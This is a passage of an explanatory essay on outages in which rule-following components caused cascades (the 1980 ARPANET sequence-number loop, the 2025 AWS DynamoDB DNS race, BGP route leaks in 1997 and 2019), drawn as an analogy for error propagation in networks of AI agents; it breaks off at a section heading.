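# Systemic failures from rule-following components: internet routing incidents and networks of AI agents

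## How internet routing works and what it means for a component to follow its rules

Internet routing is the process by which separately run networks exchange information about the addresses they can reach, so that data can travel between any two of them. Machines called routers forward the data and send each other short messages about the available paths. Each router applies fixed rules to the messages from its neighbours, with nobody directing the whole system. On most days this is enough to keep tens of thousands of networks connected, many of them run by competitors.

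The same arrangement can fail badly even when almost every part follows its instructions. Several times since 1980, routers working as specified have turned one small fault into a large outage, and occasionally they have caused a large outage without any fault. The first case was on the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. Explaining these outages requires knowing how a router picks a route and distinguishing the different things "follows its rules" can mean.

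### Networks, prefixes and messages

The unit of internet routing is the autonomous system (AS), a network or group of networks under one operator with one routing policy. Each has an identifying number. A university, a bank or a national telephone company can be an autonomous system. APNIC's *A day in the life of BGP* (2025), an analysis on the blog of the Asia-Pacific address registry, counted 83,739 of them on 8 May 2025, a day chosen because it was uneventful. About 72,000 were at the edge of the internet and announced only their own addresses. The remaining 11,500 or so carried routes for others.

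Networks announce addresses in blocks called prefixes. An address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, is a string of 32 bits, and a prefix fixes some number of bits at the front. The prefix 192.0.2.0/24 fixes the first 24 and leaves 8 free, so it covers 256 addresses. A longer prefix covers fewer addresses, and engineers call it more specific. On the ordinary Thursday in APNIC's data, networks were announcing just over a million IPv4 prefixes.

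The messages follow the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), whose current standard is *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* by Rekhter, Li and Hares (2006). Two routers in neighbouring autonomous systems open a session, a standing connection between them. Each router first sends the routes that its operator's settings allow it to share, then only changes, in messages called updates. An update can announce, replace or withdraw a route. The protocol has no periodic refresh, so a route, even a false one, stays in force until the neighbour withdraws or replaces it or the session closes.

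Each announcement carries an AS path, the list of autonomous systems it has passed through. Each network adds its own number to the list before passing the route on. The list prevents loops, because a router discards any route whose path already contains its own network's number. The path's length also serves as a rough measure of distance. Paths are short, with an average of 3.8 networks for IPv4 according to APNIC. The ten best-connected autonomous systems accounted for 82% of all the links between IPv4 networks, so an update that reaches this core soon reaches nearly everyone, whether or not it is correct.

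### How a router chooses a route

A router often has several routes to the same prefix and must choose one. *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (Gao and Rexford, 2001) divides the processing into import policy, path selection and export policy. Import policy determines which routes the router considers. It includes filters, which reject some of the routes that neighbours announce, and it can also assign each accepted route a number called the local preference. Path selection chooses the route with the highest local preference. If routes tie, the router chooses the one with the shortest AS path, and further tie-breaks ensure that only one route is selected. Export policy then determines which neighbours the router announces that route to.

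A router compares local preference before path length, so a route through five networks with a local preference of 200 beats a route through two networks with a preference of 100. Under the standard, how an operator chooses those numbers "is a local matter". The draft of a successor, *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* by Rekhter, Li and colleagues (2026), keeps this and defines both import and export policy as local.

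Two details of the 2006 standard bear on how false routes spread. One is that the function which scores a route may not take other routes as input. It cannot mark a route down for looking odd beside the alternatives. The other is that the checks on an incoming update concern its form: whether the required fields are present, whether the lengths add up, whether the path is syntactically correct. Even the check that the path begins with the number of the neighbour that sent it is optional. Nothing in the base protocol establishes whether the network at the far end of the path has any right to the prefix. (Signed records of who may announce what, known as RPKI, came later and as a separate system.)

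So far, the routes have all been to the same prefix, but prefixes can also overlap, and then a different rule applies. Fuller and Li (2006) state it in *Classless Inter-domain Routing (CIDR)*: "Forwarding in the Internet is done on a longest-match basis." Their example shows the effect. A provider holds 10.24.0.0/13, which leaves 19 bits free and so covers 524,288 addresses. One of its customers uses 512 of those addresses, 10.24.32.0/23, and also buys a connection from a second provider. The second provider announces the customer's /23.

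Suppose a distant router holds both routes, and the AS path is one network long for the /13 and six for the /23. Path selection compares only routes to the same prefix, and each of these is the only route to its prefix, so both go into the router's table. A packet for 10.24.32.7 matches both entries. The router uses the entry with the longer matching prefix, regardless of path length, so the packet takes the six-network path. A packet for 10.24.40.1 matches only the /13 and takes the one-network path.

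The rule has legitimate uses, and the customer in the example may well want its traffic to arrive through the second provider. Such uses are common. In APNIC's count, 52% of IPv4 prefixes were more specific pieces of a larger announced block. A router therefore cannot treat a prefix as suspicious just because it is more specific, and APNIC notes that BGP offers no direct way to limit how far such a prefix spreads. If an unrelated network on another continent announces 10.24.32.0/23 while the rightful holder announces only the /13, every router that accepts the false route will send that network the traffic for those 512 addresses. If the network announced the /13 instead, routers would choose between the false route and the true one by preference and path length, and the false route would probably win in some parts of the internet and lose in others.

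### Customers, peers and providers

Operators set local preferences mostly for financial reasons. A customer network pays a provider to connect it to the rest of the internet. Two networks of comparable standing may instead agree to be peers and exchange traffic between their customers free of charge. (Engineers also use "peer" for any router at the other end of a BGP session, but here it means the business relationship.) An operator normally gives routes through its customers the highest preference, because traffic sent that way earns revenue.

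Business relationships also affect which routes a network announces to its neighbors. A network has good reason to announce its customers' routes to everybody, since the customers pay to be reachable. It has no reason to carry traffic between two of its own providers, since it would be paying both of them. *Neighbor-Specific BGP*, a paper on routing policy, states the principle that a network provides transit only to its customers.

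| Route learned from | Pass on to customers | Pass on to peers | Pass on to providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer, or the network itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A peer | Yes | No | No |
| A provider | Yes | No | No |

Gao and Rexford proved that, under certain conditions, policies like these bring the whole system to a stable set of routes. They also stressed that BGP does not enforce these policies. A router with no export filter will pass a route from one provider to another provider, just as it would to a customer.

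When that happens, the result is a route leak, the spread of a route to networks that were not meant to receive it. Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues (2016), in *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks*, define a leak as the propagation of routing announcements "beyond their intended scope", which is usually set by the business relationships between networks. They report that most leaks come from accidental misconfiguration. A route hijack occurs when a network announces a prefix it has no right to, by mistake or on purpose. An incident can be both a leak and a hijack, as when a network strips the path from a route it has learned and announces the prefix as its own. Sriram and colleagues list that case among their six types of leak.

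A definition based on intention is hard to apply because route announcements don't record what was intended. The AS path lists network numbers but not who pays whom, and BGP lets operators keep their policies private. A router several networks away may therefore be unable to distinguish a leaked route from a legitimate one.

### Three senses of compliance

The most common kind of leak shows why the meaning of "compliant" matters. A small company buys connections from two large providers, One and Two, which are peers of each other. The company's router learns a route from One and passes it to Two. Two already has a direct route from One to the same prefix, but its settings rank customers' routes above peers' routes, so it switches to the path through the company. Two announces customers' routes to all its customers, peers and providers, so it announces this one too. Traffic meant to pass between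 the two large providers now goes through the small company's link. Sriram and colleagues call this a hairpin turn. The data may still arrive by the roundabout path, or the company's equipment may become overloaded and drop it.

The company's router followed the protocol standard, which leaves the choice of routes to export to local policy. It also followed its configuration as written, though the operator had perhaps forgotten a filter or written a wrong one. But it broke the custom that a network passes a provider's routes only to its customers, and nothing in the protocol or the configuration enforced that custom. A component can therefore comply with the standard and with its settings and still violate a norm that everyone else depends on.

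Provider Two's routers caused most of the damage, even though they complied in all three senses. They followed the standard, which requires them to use the route with the highest preference, and they followed their settings. They also followed the export custom, which allows a route from a customer to go to anybody.

Two arguably neglected a custom of its own, since a careful provider filters what its customers announce. *Route Leak Prevention and Detection Using Roles in UPDATE and OPEN Messages* attributes most leaks to misconfigured or absent filters or to poor coordination between networks. But this neglect is an operator's omission, and an inspection of Two's routers would find no defects. The paper specifies an extension meant to close this gap by making the custom part of the protocol. The two ends of a session agree on who is customer and who is provider, and routers then mark and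 reject leaked routes automatically. The extension is optional, so the custom becomes binding only where operators configure it.

Two routers can both conform to an internet standard even though one performs a check that the other skips, because standards use words such as "must", "should" and "may" to set different levels of requirement. For the incidents of the past four decades, it is useful to define a compliant component narrowly, as one that does what its specification and its operator's settings require. Whether it also followed custom has to be judged separately in each case.

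The leak also shows the difference between an incident's trigger, the event that starts it, and the behaviour that spreads it. One missing filter at a small company triggered the leak, which then spread through ordinary route selection at a large provider and at every network that took the provider's route in turn. A cascade is a failure in which each affected part causes further parts to fail or to pass the fault on. Explaining a cascade only by its trigger leaves out how it became large.

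### Why the question comes up for AI agents

Routers are non-agentic components. They apply fixed rules and do not plan or pursue goals. The term "AI agent" now usually means a system built on a language model that plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, observes the result and repeats. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such agents with traditional rule-based software, which is more predictable and less flexible. It also excludes fixed pipelines that only call a language model at set points, although errors can cascade through those too. The paper uses "plans" to mean that an agent produces output one would associate with planning in a person, and makes no claim about what goes on inside the agent.

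Reid and colleagues' guide for organisations that deploy several agents at once, published by the Gradient Institute in Australia, warns, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." If that is right, testing agents one at a time cannot show whether a group of them is safe. The warning is a premise of the guide, not an experimental result. The mechanism behind it is that one agent makes an error, and a second relies on the faulty output in its own work and passes the error on. Reid and colleagues say that the agents of mid-2025 typically accepted such input uncritically, where a human colleague might have questioned it.

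The likeness to a router accepting a neighbour's route is clear, but the setting differs. The guide covers agents that a single organisation configures and controls, and leaves agents with separate owners, conflicting aims and no common oversight to later work. Internet routing has always involved separately owned networks, with private policies and competing operators, and its failures are unusually well documented. It also provides a baseline that no group of AI agents can, because routers have no goals to conceal and cannot collude. When a group of agents fails in a way that routers have also failed, the failure alone is therefore not evidence that any agent wanted it.

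## ARPANET 1980 and Amazon 2025: components that misjudged which message was newest

A machine that receives two conflicting instructions has to determine which is newer, often using only a number attached to each. On the ARPANET in 1980 and at Amazon in 2025, machines compared these numbers exactly as programmed, and this caused a large outage both times.

### How the ARPANET numbered its updates

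According to Haughney (1980) in *ARPANET Newsletter*, the network had over 66 nodes and an estimated four to five thousand users that July. Each node was a minicomputer called an IMP (Interface Message Processor). The engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman managed all the nodes from one control centre, and every node ran the same routing scheme. BGP and the many separately owned networks it connects did not exist yet.

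On 27 October 1980, almost every ARPANET node lost contact with almost every other, and the control centre began receiving calls from all around the country. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (RFC 789), by Rosen (1981), one of the firm's engineers, is the main account.

In normal operation, each node measured the delay on the lines to its neighbours and put the results in a routing update. It had to issue between one and twelve updates a minute, which then spread by flooding. A node that received an update compared its sequence number with that of the last update it had accepted from the same origin. If the new number was later, the node stored the update and sent it to all its neighbours, including the one it came from, which took the returning copy as an acknowledgement. If the number was earlier, the node discarded the update.

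The sequence number had six bits, so it ran from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0. A larger number was therefore not always a newer one. Rosen gives the rule that the nodes used. Update n is LATER than update m if and only if one of two conditions holds:

- (a) n > m, and n − m ≤ 32
- (b) n < m, and m − n > 32

Clause (a) covers the ordinary case, and clause (b) covers the restart at 0. For example, update 2 counts as later than update 60 because 60 − 2 = 58, which is more than 32.

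The rule works only if updates with widely separated numbers never circulate at the same time. The designers had good reason to expect they wouldn't. At a dozen updates a minute, a node needed two minutes and 40 seconds to advance 32 numbers, and an update usually reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second. Number 8 should have stopped circulating long before the node issued number 40.

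### Three updates that replaced each other

When the engineers examined the memory of several nodes, they found nearly all the buffers full of routing updates waiting to be processed. The updates all came from node 50, and their sequence numbers repeated in the queue in the order 8, 40, 44 because of the rule nodes used to decide which update was newer.

| Comparison | Difference | Clause that applies | Result |
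|---|---|---|---|
| 44 and 40 | 44 − 40 = 4, not more than 32 | (a) | 44 is later than 40 |
| 40 and 8 | 40 − 8 = 32, not more than 32 | (a) | 40 is later than 8 |
| 8 and 44 | 44 − 8 = 36, more than 32 | (b) | 8 is later than 44 |

A node holding 8 replaced it with 40, then with 44, then with 8 again, and at each step it sent the "new" update to all its neighbours, which did the same. None of the three updates could permanently replace the others. The cap of a dozen updates a minute did not stop this, because it limited only the node that created an update, and node 50 was creating none, having dropped off the network before the trouble spread.

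Processing the updates took most of each node's computing time and buffer space. Neighbouring nodes tested the line between them by exchanging short greetings, and a node with no free buffers could not receive one. Its software then declared the line down. This second rule worked as its designers intended, but it turned an overload into a loss of contact. Users who tried to reach another site got the message "net trouble", which meant no physical path existed, although the lines were mostly sound.

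### Where the copies came from

Getting from 8 to 40 should have taken minutes and left 31 other updates in between, and the engineers found no trace of those. They first suspected that node 50's clock had run ten or a hundred times too fast. Then they wrote the numbers in binary:

- 44 is 101100
- 40 is 101000
- 8 is 001000

Dropping one bit from 44 gives 40, and dropping another gives 8. Apart from their numbers, the three updates were identical. Rosen concluded that there had probably been only one real update, 44, whose number lost a bit twice. The original could also have been 8, with bits added, but hardware of that kind dropped bits far more often than it gained them. Suspicion fell on node 50 and its neighbor, node 29 at Aberdeen. Node 50 had been malfunctioning in its communication with node 29 just before the outage, and node 29 was still running and dropping bits.

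Each update packet carried a checksum, a number computed from its contents, so that a node could detect a bit lost in transit. But a node did not keep the packet. It copied the contents into its tables, and if a neighbour failed to return a receipt in time, it built a new packet from the tables and sent that. The tables had no checksum. If a bit dropped out in memory, the new packet's checksum was computed from the corrupted contents, so the receiving node could not detect the error.

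Rosen acknowledges that this gap was a choice. Checking the tables at every access would have used a lot of scarce processor time or memory to prevent a problem that might arise once a year. This was the first in a year and a half. The hardware also had parity checking, which should catch single dropped bits, but the operators had switched it off. Most of its alarms were false, and each one halted the machine until somebody went to the site to restart it.

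### Why the repair took hours

The engineers first tried restarting the nodes in their own building. Those nodes worked well until they rejoined the network, when their neighbours sent them the three updates again and they failed like the rest. Rosen writes that restarting every node at the same moment would have cleared the problem immediately, but the control centre had no quick way to do that.

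Within an hour, the engineers found a cure that worked, a patch that made every node ignore updates from node 50. Most nodes had no staff on site, and the control centre could reach them only through the network itself, a dependence that Facebook's engineers would also run into in 2021. On a normal day the patch would have reached every node within minutes, but Rosen says distribution could take three or four hours with the network in that state. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on October 27th* reports that the whole outage lasted four hours.

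The firm could read the memory of the nodes and see the same three numbers in all of them, which nobody could do on today's internet. Even so, the decisive evidence came from close study of a few memory dumps. The nodes had no alarm for a process that was using too much of the machine, and Rosen wanted to add one. A node that detected such a process could then put itself into a waiting state from which the control centre could reload it.

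### A one-character fix

"The routing code was working correctly," Rosen writes, and the routes it produced were correct and consistent. In Rosen's view, the real problem was that a high-priority process had run out of control and starved the others, and it was incidental that the process was routing. This is a persuasive account of the nodes, which were compliant in the narrow sense, except for whichever machine dropped the bits. It is a little generous to the specification, because a definition of "later" that can run in a circle is itself a weakness.

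Rosen's firm changed the definition by replacing "≤" with "<" in clause (a). Neither 40 nor 8 is now later than the other, because their difference is exactly 32, and this breaks the circle. Rosen called the fix simple and conservative and warned that it could not guarantee against related problems.

*Serial Number Arithmetic* (Elz and Bush, 1996) confirms that warning. It defines the same kind of comparison for the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns names such as example.com into numeric addresses. Like Rosen's repaired rule, its rule leaves numbers exactly half the range apart unordered, but the ordering can still be circular. In its example with eight-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255, 100 is greater than 0, 200 is greater than 100, and 0 is greater than 200.

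Under the repaired ARPANET rule, dropped bits can still produce such a circle if two copies of an update lose different bits, but not if a single copy loses one bit after another, as apparently happened in 1980. With a single copy, losing the leading bit lowers the number by at least 32, and the strict clause (a) never ranks the higher number as later across a gap that wide, so no circle can close. With two copies of update 56 (111000), one could lose its second bit and become 40 (101000), while the other loses its first and third and becomes 16 (010000). Then 56 is later than 40 by 16, 40 is later than 16 by 24, and 16 is later than 56 under clause (b), because the difference is 40. This would take more bad luck than the original accident did.

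Sequence numbers that never restart at 0 cannot form a circle in which each number counts as newer than the one before it, and routing eventually adopted this kind of numbering. According to *10 papers* (2007), a reading list in a networking journal, Perlman's 1983 paper identified the problems in the ARPANET scheme and proposed a partly circular numbering, which later designers simplified to a linear one.

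### Amazon's address plans

In Amazon's October 2025 outage, the plans were easy to put in order, but one worker checked the order and then took too long to act on it.

DynamoDB is a database service from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and many other AWS services depend on it. Programs find it by looking up its name in the DNS. In each region, the name leads to hundreds of load balancers, machines that distribute incoming requests. Their addresses and capacities change all the time, so software maintains the DNS records. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two parts of this software. A Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers and each one's share of traffic. Workers called Enactors take the latest plan and write it into Route 53, Amazon's DNS service, for one name after another. Three Enactors do this independently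 in separate zones, so that the work continues if one fails.

Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It does not repeat the check as it moves through the names, but it normally finishes quickly enough that the result still holds.

On the night of 19 October one Enactor fell far behind. The AWS summary speaks only of unusually high delays. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, was more specific in a conference talk, which Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, transcribed by machine. Only one Enactor at a time may update a given name, and it holds a lock while it does so. The others wait and try again. Howard would have expected the three to lose out about equally often, but this time the same Enactor lost several times in a row, and its waiting periods added up. Then four things happened:

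1. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan to all the names and started a clean-up, which deletes plans many generations older than the one just applied.
2. The delayed Enactor finally got the lock for DynamoDB's main regional name and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had passed long before.
3. The clean-up reached the old plan, found it old enough to delete, and deleted it, although it was now the plan in use. The name no longer led to any address.
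4. None of the Enactors could install a replacement. Each update also had to save a pointer to the plan it replaced, in case an operator wanted to go back, and there was no longer a plan to point to. The two changes had to succeed together or not at all, so both failed.

The designers had allowed for an old plan briefly coming back, Howard said, because the next update would correct it. But they had not imagined a plan so old that the clean-up would remove it.

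Two outside engineers rebuilt the sequence from the public summary. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, wrote a small model with one Planner and two Enactors and ran a program that tries every possible order of their steps. The program found a failure with only four plans. The faster Enactor applies plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2, but leaves plan 3 as too recent. The slower one then applies plan 3, which it had checked earlier. The faster one resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3. In Demirbas's *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), the failure could not occur while the model treated an Enactor's work as a single uninterruptible action, but it appeared once Demirbas split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Neither model uses Amazon's code, so they show only that the published explanation is sufficient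 to produce the failure. The evidence that this is what happened comes from Howard's account.

### Fourteen and a half hours

The address disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and by 12:38 a.m. engineers had traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records. Hundreds of alarms were going off, and Howard's team took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. Many of their repair tools were useless because they needed a working Enactor. The engineers restored the records by hand at 2:25 a.m. Customers could connect again over the next 15 minutes, as their systems discarded the stored answer that the name had no address.

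That ended the original fault after less than three hours, but AWS dates the end of the whole event to 2:20 p.m. Knock-on failures took up most of the extra time. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers keeps a lease on each one and needs DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases ran out across the region. Once it returned, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts expired before they finished and went back in the queue. The system kept working without making progress, much as the ARPANET's nodes had. Unlike on the ARPANET, restarting selected machines helped, because engineers also held back incoming work, which kept the queues from filling up again.

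InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage affected most services in Northern Virginia, Amazon's most popular region. According to Jacobson's *What is DNS?* (2025), millions of people could not load familiar websites and apps, though the servers behind them were still running. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was out for hours. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide because the same accident could have happened in any region. Howard said that the corrected version was running everywhere by 28 October.

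### A hardware fault and a design flaw

The ARPANET outage began with a hardware fault, whereas the Amazon outage began when an unlucky run of waits for a lock exposed a latent design flaw. Both systems' rules for deciding what was newest relied on an assumption about time. The ARPANET's rule assumed that updates 32 or more places apart would never meet, but a faulty machine caused them to. Amazon's rule assumed that a plan that was newest at the start of a job would still be recent at the end, but one worker was too slow for that to hold. In both cases, the rest of the system then processed the result as it normally would.

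The two failures needed different repairs. The ARPANET's comparison rule was defective because it could rank three updates in a circle, each newer than the one before, and a better rule removed that particular circle. A better rule would not have helped at Amazon, where the delayed Enactor needed to repeat the comparison at the moment it wrote, with no gap in which another worker could act, and the clean-up needed to make sure that a plan was not in use before deleting it.

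It is also less clear at Amazon which rules the components followed. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Joe Vaccaro of the network equipment maker Cisco presents the outage as two systems each working correctly, and as a preview of what AI agents will do to shared infrastructure. (The agent outage in the article is an invented scenario.) The Enactors did run their code as written. But when Howard's team built a mathematical model of the system after the outage, they found that the original design did not have the flaw. Small changes over the years had caused the running code to depart from that design, so checking the design at the outset would not have revealed the problem.

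Testing the finished parts would probably not have caught it either. Howard said a test of this code could run a million times without hitting the order of events that caused the failure. Lorin Hochstein, in Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), counts five mechanisms that combined to produce the outage: the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the saved pointer for rolling back. Engineers had added all five to make the system more reliable.

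## Route leaks in 1997, 2019 and 2026: false routes that routers correctly preferred

On the ARPANET and at Amazon, one company could inspect and repair all the parts. A false route on the internet can spread within minutes to networks with thousands of other owners. In three leaks, in 1997, 2019 and 2026, a few parties made mistakes, and many more routers then preferred the resulting routes, as their rules required. The false routes arose differently each time. In 1997 a router corrupted real routes, in 2019 commercial software generated made-up routes by design, and in 2026 a configuration change sent real routes to the wrong neighbours.

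### AS 7007

MAI Network Services was a small American provider with two autonomous systems. One of them, AS 7007, had a line to Sprint, a large backbone operator. The other connected to several networks at MAE-East, an exchange point near Washington. MAI's director of network services, Bono (1997), in *7007 Explanation and Apology*, told the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) what had happened on 25 April 1997. In Eastern time, the sequence was this:

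- **11:30 a.m.** A customer that was itself an internet provider sent the AS 7007 router 23,000 routes. MAI rejected routes from this customer only if they contained MAI's own network numbers, and these did not. The router broke the routes into more specific ones, deleted their AS paths and announced them to Sprint as if the addresses belonged to MAI.
- **11:45.** An alarm for oversized routing tables had gone off at MAI, which shut down the session with Sprint and telephoned Sprint's engineers.
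- **12:00 noon.** Other providers kept calling to complain, so MAI restarted the router. It announced a full set of routes again, this time with normal paths and sizes, until MAI added filters.
- **12:15 p.m.** MAI unplugged all its equipment.
- **12:25.** Sprint called to say it was about to cut the line, because it still had the routes. By then the router had no power.

Routers elsewhere preferred the false routes because a more specific route takes the traffic however long its AS path is. Borchers (1997), in *routes to hit 50,000 soon?*, wrote that Sprint "began appearing as the best-path to everywhere". Avi Freedman, who ran another provider, reported that afternoon in *7007: From the horse's mouth* (Freedman, 1997) that one customer found the false routes overriding routes inside its own network, because some of its internal prefixes were shorter than the false ones.

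Nobody has a firm count of the false routes. Bono gives 73,000 or more, and Freedman heard from MAI that Sprint's router took 72,000 before it "melted". Freedman's own core routers held about 60,000 routes, and Van Allen (1997), replying to him, remembered seeing 70,000 at one point. But Freedman's 60,000, and possibly every other figure, is the size of a whole routing table, including legitimate routes. MAI had set its alarm at 45,000 lines, so an ordinary table was presumably smaller than that. The number of false routes may therefore have been well below 73,000. RISKS Digest (1997) carried a report of "something like 50,000" addresses pointing to MAI. A later retelling, *Murphy's Law Strikes Again*, gives a table of 250,000 entries, far above any figure in the messages of the time.

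The starting time is also slightly uncertain. An operator who signed as John B. (1997) dated the first false routes to about 7:45 Pacific time (10:45 Eastern), 45 minutes before Bono's time of 11:30 Eastern.

It is also unclear how the router came to rewrite the routes. Bono called it an "as yet unexplained twist of bits", and MAI suspected a bug in the BGP software of the manufacturer, Bay Networks. Twelve years later, in *Re: Fiber cut in SF area*, Gilmore (2009) recalled instead that MAI had copied its BGP routes into RIP, an older protocol that carried no prefix lengths, and then back into BGP. A router using RIP would have had to infer each length from the address, and for many blocks it would have inferred /24. This fits an observation by Stephen Misel, quoted in *Wow, AS7007!* (Thibaudeau, 1997), who had several /18 blocks and found that only the first /24 of each seemed affected.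 However, Bono had stated emphatically that the router was not running RIP or anything like it.

The cause affects whether MAI's router counts as compliant. If a bug deleted the AS paths, the router broke the BGP standard, but if the operators had configured it to copy routes through RIP, it followed its settings, which were dangerous. Either way, MAI had broken the custom that a provider checks what its customers announce, as Bono acknowledged: "Not having a filter imposed on the inbound side was our error."

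Sprint had also neglected this custom, or at least followed it too loosely. According to Gilmore, it filtered MAI's routes by AS path alone, and every false route passed because its path now consisted only of 7007. Corbato (1997) asked on the day of the leak why the provider had not filtered. By 28 April, Swain (1997) had announced in *MAI.net filters* that Sprint would accept only routes to addresses belonging to MAI and its customers. But Sprint's routers had followed their settings when they accepted the false routes, and the networks that took the routes from Sprint had not broken the standard, their settings or the export custom.

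### Why the routes outlived the router

Hannan (1997) wrote in *seeing the trees in the forest of confusion* that the source was isolated within 60 minutes of the start, but that the false routes kept spreading for more than two hours after that. Turning off the AS 7007 router should have removed them, because a BGP router that loses a route is supposed to send its neighbours a withdrawal, which they pass on. Bono reports that Sprint's engineers still could not clear the routes at 2:14 p.m. because they "just keep appearing again".

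Three days after the incident, the router manufacturer Cisco identified a bug. Chandra (1997) explained in *Re: MAI.net filters* that when operators put several outside neighbours into a group and thousands of updates were waiting, some members of the group might never receive a withdrawal. The bug did not appear under light traffic. The affected routers violated the protocol by failing to send a required message. Their neighbours kept the false routes alive just by following the protocol, because BGP routes do not expire.

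The operators' attempts to help made some of this worse. Freedman's staff kept closing and reopening sessions to get rid of the false routes, but Sprint and two other large backbones still had them, and each reopened session brought a fresh copy of the neighbour's table. Many routers also used damping, a rule that sets aside any route that appears and disappears too often. Half the operators on the internet were resetting sessions, which made the false routes come and go. Freedman reports that routers which had set aside a false route did not fall back on the true, less specific one, and that the traffic went nowhere. Net Access, Freedman's company, had to announce its customers' addresses in smaller pieces to get them back online, which added more routes. Van Allen found a couple of thousand damped paths on routers at the exchange about four hours after the main event.

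The incident looked worse to some observers than to others. To Misel it looked as though "most of the internet disappeared", whereas Hannan called it a brownout and knew of a backbone whose load fell by only 15%. Bradner (1997) wrote in *An Internet logic brownout* that most places recovered within about an hour and a few took up to seven and a half hours. Bono had heard of routes lingering on the West Coast until about 7 p.m., which agrees with that upper figure. Partan (1997) recalled in June that the routes had lasted at least 24 hours, but misidentified the network as AS 7700, so the memory may not be reliable. Partan was then dealing with another leak of more than 8,000 routes, some of which had also persisted in networks that had not yet installed Cisco's fix.

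### Invented routes in 2019

The second leak began with a route optimiser, software that creates false routes in normal operation. It adjusts a network's routes so that traffic takes the cheaper or faster of several outgoing connections. It can do this by raising the local preference of a real route, or by splitting a prefix into two more specific ones and attaching the preferred connection to those. In the second case, the network's own routers follow the invented routes because of the longest-match rule, while the original route stays in the table. If the invented routes remain inside the network, they don't affect other networks.

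Job Snijders, an engineer at the backbone operator NTT, warned the NANOG list about the more-specific routes that optimisers invent: "You simply cannot expect that those more-specifics will never escape" (*BGP Optimizers*, 2017). He argued that an operator who leaks pieces of its own prefix is at least the right destination for the traffic, but one who leaks invented pieces of somebody else's prefix takes the real owner offline. He recommended optimisers that change only the preference of routes a network has received.

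Two years later, on 24 June 2019, the routes leaked. DQE Communications, a provider in Pennsylvania, was using an optimiser made by Noction. *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet*, written that day by Cloudflare, one of the companies hit, gives an example. Cloudflare, which delivers websites on behalf of their owners, announced the prefix 104.20.0.0/20, a block of 4,096 addresses. The optimiser had split it into 104.20.0.0/21 and 104.20.8.0/21, of 2,048 addresses each. DQE sent these routes, along with its others, to a customer, the metals company Allegheny Technologies. Allegheny also bought a connection from Verizon and passed the routes on to Verizon, which accepted them and announced them to the rest of the internet.

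Levy (2019), in *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts*, reconstructed the leak from a public archive fed by route collectors, servers that record the announcements volunteering networks receive. The leak lasted from 10:34:25 to 12:38:54 UTC, and routes for at least 101 Cloudflare prefixes passed through Verizon. A typical path ran from Deutsche Telekom through Verizon, Allegheny, DQE and the large backbone Level 3 to Cloudflare, so Cloudflare appeared as the origin of prefixes it had never announced. Telecom Italia's traffic was affected even though it had a direct connection to Cloudflare. The longest-match rule would produce this result, because the direct route was for the less specific /20.

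At the worst point, Cloudflare lost about 15% of its global traffic. Cloudflare's own list covered only part of the leak. Andree Toonk, who posted an analysis during the leak, counted about 2,400 affected networks. The Register, quoted by Slashdot (2019), reported that the leak affected more than 20,000 prefixes, or about 2% of the internet, and lasted nearly three hours. Levy's timestamps are better evidence for the duration, at least for Cloudflare's routes.

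Cloudflare attributed the outage to three networks receiving far more traffic than they could carry. Snijders (2019) described another way such leaks do damage. When an ordinary leak spreads a real route, the leaking network usually has a working path to the destination, and the worst result is congestion. An invented route may have no working path behind it, in which case packets loop and never arrive. Snijders was replying to Mike Hammett, who had pointed out that optimisers do harm only where filters fail, and that other mistakes get through the same gap more often. Hammett seems right about frequency, but that does not answer Snijders's point about severity.

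Cloudflare's engineers had trouble reaching DQE and Verizon because it was early morning on the American East Coast. They eventually got through by telephone to someone at DQE, who ended the leak by stopping the announcements to Allegheny. More than eight hours later, Verizon had still not replied.

The parties complied to different degrees:

- **The optimiser** did what its maker and DQE had set it to do. Noction confirmed that its software had generated the routes, and defended the use of more specific prefixes as common practice.
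- **DQE** could properly send a customer every route it had, but the invented ones should have stayed at home.
- **Allegheny** broke the export custom in the most ordinary way, by passing one provider's routes to another.
- **Verizon's routers** chose and announced the routes as the standard and their settings required. Verizon as an operator had neglected to filter a customer. A public registry listed the networks to expect behind Allegheny and DQE, and Levy notes that Cloudflare was not among them.

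Noction blamed inadequate filtering at all three networks, but its own product could mark routes with NO_EXPORT, a BGP tag that tells a router not to announce a route beyond its own network. According to *Issue with Noction IRP default setting* (Snijders, 2020), Noction added this option after an incident in 2015 but left it off by default. Noction replied to such criticism that routers often lose the tag and that it does not suit companies with several autonomous systems. Snijders had also warned in 2017 against relying on it. Even so, the tag would have stopped some leaks, and operators who never looked at the setting went without it.

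A similar leak had occurred earlier that month. According to APNIC's *Large European routing leak sends traffic through China Telecom* (2019), a Swiss data centre company leaked over 70,000 routes to China Telecom on 6 June, some for more than two hours. China Telecom announced the routes globally and then carried traffic for large European mobile networks. Many of the leaked routes were more specific pieces of other prefixes, which suggests, but does not prove, that an optimiser was involved.

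### A missing condition in Miami

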